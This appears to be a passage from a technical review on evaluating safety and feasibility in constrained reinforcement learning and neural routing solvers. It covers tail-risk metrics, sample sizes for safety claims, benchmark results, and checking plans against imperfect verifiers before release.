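Taking the best of 1,280 attempts hides that half of them fail. Eight attempts help POMO surprisingly little. If each had an independent 39.26% chance of failing, all eight would fail on only 0.06% of problems. But the failures are concentrated in certain problems, where nearly every attempt fails. POMO's attempts also use rotations and reflections of the same map, which makes repeated mistakes more likely. If each attempt at a problem fails with probability q, all k attempts fail with probability qᵏ, and the share of unsolved problems is the average of qᵏ over all problems, with the hardest problems contributing the most.

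The share of unsolved problems matters when the program can check several finished plans before using one. An agent that gets only one attempt needs a low share of infeasible attempts. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* reports infeasibility only for the best solution to each problem, so its figures can't show how often a single attempt would be infeasible.

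Average route lengths can also mislead, because they usually cover only the solved problems. With its normal running time, the route optimiser LKH-3 solved 99.9% of hard 100-stop problems, with an average length of 51.24. With only 0.9 seconds per problem, it solved 2.7%, but its average length looked better, at 49.94. A fair comparison uses only the problems that both methods solved.

### Violations during training and afterwards

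Violations during training do damage if the agent learns on real equipment, but in a simulator they waste only computing time. *CSPO* (2026) measures the share of training rounds, after the first 30%, in which the average cost is over the limit, and the number of rounds the agent needs to get back under it. These figures help in choosing a training method, but they measure a series of changing policies rather than the one that is deployed.

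The return reached during training can differ a lot from the final policy's return. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a simulated walking robot that reached a return of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training. The final policy scored −628 when tested without random exploration.

### Average cost and the worst episodes

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming use this example to argue for also reporting the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the budget.

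Five standard constrained algorithms, tested on three tasks in which a simulated robot navigates among hazards, produced no tail-safe policies. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In one task, CPO met the budget with an average cost of 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139.

Stronger constraints didn't solve this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including one that added the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL, and one with a multiplier that responded to the worst recent episodes instead of the average. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130.

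Robots running under a speed limit were much easier to control. A method that penalises the predicted cost of the worst outcomes was tail-safe in every run with three of the four robots. Simpler versions also worked on the two robots they were tested on. In single runs on those same two robots, a standard algorithm became tail-safe when the limit on its average cost during training was 5 or 10 instead of 25. Lowering this limit is an easy remedy to try first, though it may reduce return.

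According to Tetteh and Fleming, the tail was controllable when the agent could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding. One running robot stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes and still earned a high return. In one navigation task, the safe episodes earned almost nothing, and in another, only 7% of episodes were both safe and rewarding. A designer can check for safe, rewarding episodes before raising a penalty further. However, the evidence is only an association, because every success was in a running task and every failure in a navigation task.

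They also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, with one training run per setting. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst 10% had an average cost of 116. The share of episodes within budget therefore doesn't measure how far the others exceed it.

Even tail safety is too weak for a limit that applies to every episode. If nine of the ten worst episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 250, their average is 25, which meets a limit of 25 even though one episode far exceeded it. If the cost only records whether an episode violated the constraint, the measure adds no information, because a violation rate of 2% becomes 20% among the worst tenth. The violation rate and the largest violation are more informative in both cases.

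Whether a policy passes can depend on whether the limit applies to the average or to each episode. GS and colleagues trained their constrained policies with an average limit of 25 but tested them with a per-episode limit of 100. For a four-legged robot under small disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3.2% with that test limit and 79.5% with a per-episode limit of 25.

### How many episodes a safety claim needs

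A test with no violations puts an upper bound on the violation rate but can't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent episodes all have no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. So 100 episodes without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such episodes.

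Supporting the same claim takes about 4,750 episodes if one violation occurs and about 6,300 if two occur. GS and colleagues give exact numbers for a looser claim, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. This takes 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, and distinguishing that from 5% takes a lot of data.

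A tester can start with a few episodes and add more while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort but weakens the guarantee unless the calculation accounts for the extensions. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time passes the 45-episode test about 10% of the time, as intended. If the tester may extend a failed test to 77 episodes and then to 105, the policy passes about 18% of the time. To avoid this increase, the tester can either fix the number of episodes in advance or use a stricter bound at each stage.

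Averages are harder to guarantee than rates. In a navigation task, one policy's average return over 10,000 episodes was 21.7, but the guaranteed lower bound was −278, because the bound has to allow for rare episodes with extreme returns.

All these bounds assume that the episodes are independent and that the test conditions match those in deployment. A hundred runs of a deterministic policy on the same delivery problem count as one test. A courier policy tested only on quiet mornings could pass 3,000 times and still deliver late during rush hour.

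GS and colleagues measured how much test conditions can affect results. In the same navigation task, the policy broke the safety limit in 2.1% of episodes and failed to reach the goal in 0.8%. With random sensor errors scaled to a tenth of each reading's range, these figures rose to 15.2% and 62%. Errors of the same relative size in the robot's actions made almost no difference. Running more episodes without sensor noise would have made the estimates of the lower rates more precise, but would not have revealed the higher rates under noise.

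### How current algorithms do on operational problems

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, tested eight constrained algorithms on planning problems from industry, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The main comparison covers eight problems, one of them with random machine failures. A conventional solver can find the best solution to the deterministic problems while meeting every constraint, which gives a reference for the trained agents. The table shows how many algorithms stayed within budget on average over ten test episodes:

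| Problem | Algorithms within budget | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory in a supply chain | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Power grid with batteries | 6 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Switching generators on and off | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance, random failures | 2 of 8 | 7.88 |
| Compressor maintenance, no random failures | 1 of 8 | 19.85 |
| Blending materials to a specification | 0 of 8 | 180.22 |
| Production scheduling, simpler version | 0 of 8 | 71 |
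| Production scheduling, separate units | 0 of 8 | 71 |

Only 22 of the 64 combinations stayed within budget. The most successful algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization with a learned multiplier, stayed within budget on five problems, and on three of those it also came within 35% of the best possible reward. CPO stayed within budget on four problems.

These counts would be lower for constraints that allow no violations. Only ten combinations had a reported cost of 0, and eight of those were in the inventory problem. Rewards there ranged from −14,387 to 7,599, so meeting the constraint was a poor indicator of the plan's quality. In the maintenance problem without random failures, the two algorithms with the highest reward both had a cost of 11,461.

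Judging the algorithms by their training costs would often have been misleading. In six of the eight problems, at least one algorithm's test cost differed from its final training cost by more than 100 units and more than 30%.

One of the additional problems is closer to an end-of-episode constraint. The agent sets an air separation plant's production every hour for a week, but the environment checks whether the plant has met demand only at the end of each day. All eight algorithms failed by a wide margin, with costs of at least 11,747. The delay may be partly responsible, but the cost also counts overfilled tanks, so the result doesn't isolate the delay's effect. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their hardest problems partly to delayed feedback and partly to scheduling decisions where a tiny change in an action can make a plan infeasible.

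### The final check before use

A program that can check a finished plan quickly and exactly should check every plan before releasing it. If a plan is infeasible, the program can reject it and get another from the policy. After a set number of failed attempts, it can pass the problem to a conventional solver or a person. If neither can respond in time, the system needs a safe default, such as keeping the current schedule.

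The designer also has to test the fallback and leave enough time for it to run. On Bi and colleagues' hard 100-stop problems, LKH-3 took about 3.2 minutes per problem, while the trained solver took about a second. OR-Tools, another conventional solver, left 89% of the same problems unsolved.

If an agent acts on each decision immediately, it needs a monitor that predicts violations during the episode. *SMARLA* (2023) computes a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a violation at each step and triggers a safety mechanism when the interval crosses 50%. Triggering when the upper end crosses 50% gives an earlier warning than waiting for the lower end, but is likely to cause more false alarms.

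Resampling becomes risky when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose each attempt is feasible with probability p, and the checker accepts feasible plans with probability τ and infeasible ones with probability f. The program makes N independent attempts, picks one of the accepted plans at random, and gives no answer if there are none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of a feasible answer is then

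(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, and a/s is the share of accepted attempts that are truly feasible. More attempts make an answer more likely, but they can't raise the probability of a feasible one above a/s. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the same limit for a program that resamples until the checker accepts an attempt.

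For example, suppose 20% of attempts are feasible, and the checker accepts 95% of feasible plans and 5% of infeasible ones:

| Attempts | Feasible answer | Infeasible answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% |

Ten attempts solve four times as many problems but also release four times as many infeasible plans. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concludes that if false acceptances do enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. In this example, zero is best when an infeasible plan does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a feasible one does good.

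An acceptance after many rejections is less trustworthy, because the rejections suggest that the problem is hard. If only 1% of attempts at a problem are feasible, 16% of the same checker's acceptances are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that mathematical answers that pass only after many attempts are more often false acceptances. Handing a problem over after a fixed number of rejections is therefore safer than continuing until something passes.

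Repeating the check helps only if its errors are random. If each check has an independent 5% chance of accepting an infeasible plan, requiring a majority of three checks reduces that chance to 0.7%. Repetition doesn't help if the checker always accepts the same 5% of infeasible plans. Different checkers can also share mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. On those problems, adding judges to a majority vote could make accepted answers less reliable.

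When checking is slow, a program must choose between trying more proposals and checking each one more times. With 60 seconds available, 1 second per proposal and 5 seconds per check, it can check ten proposals once each or three proposals three times each. Iyengar's method uses a small pilot test with known answers to choose the split. On language-model tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best split, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Running quick tests first can also save time by removing obvious failures. For example, a solar plant design that is over budget can be rejected before anyone simulates its salt temperature.

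If an accurate check is too slow to run on every plan, the designer can use it to audit a faster one. The program releases plans that pass the fast check, and the designer runs the slow check on a random sample of them. If 300 sampled plans are all feasible, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of released plans are infeasible.
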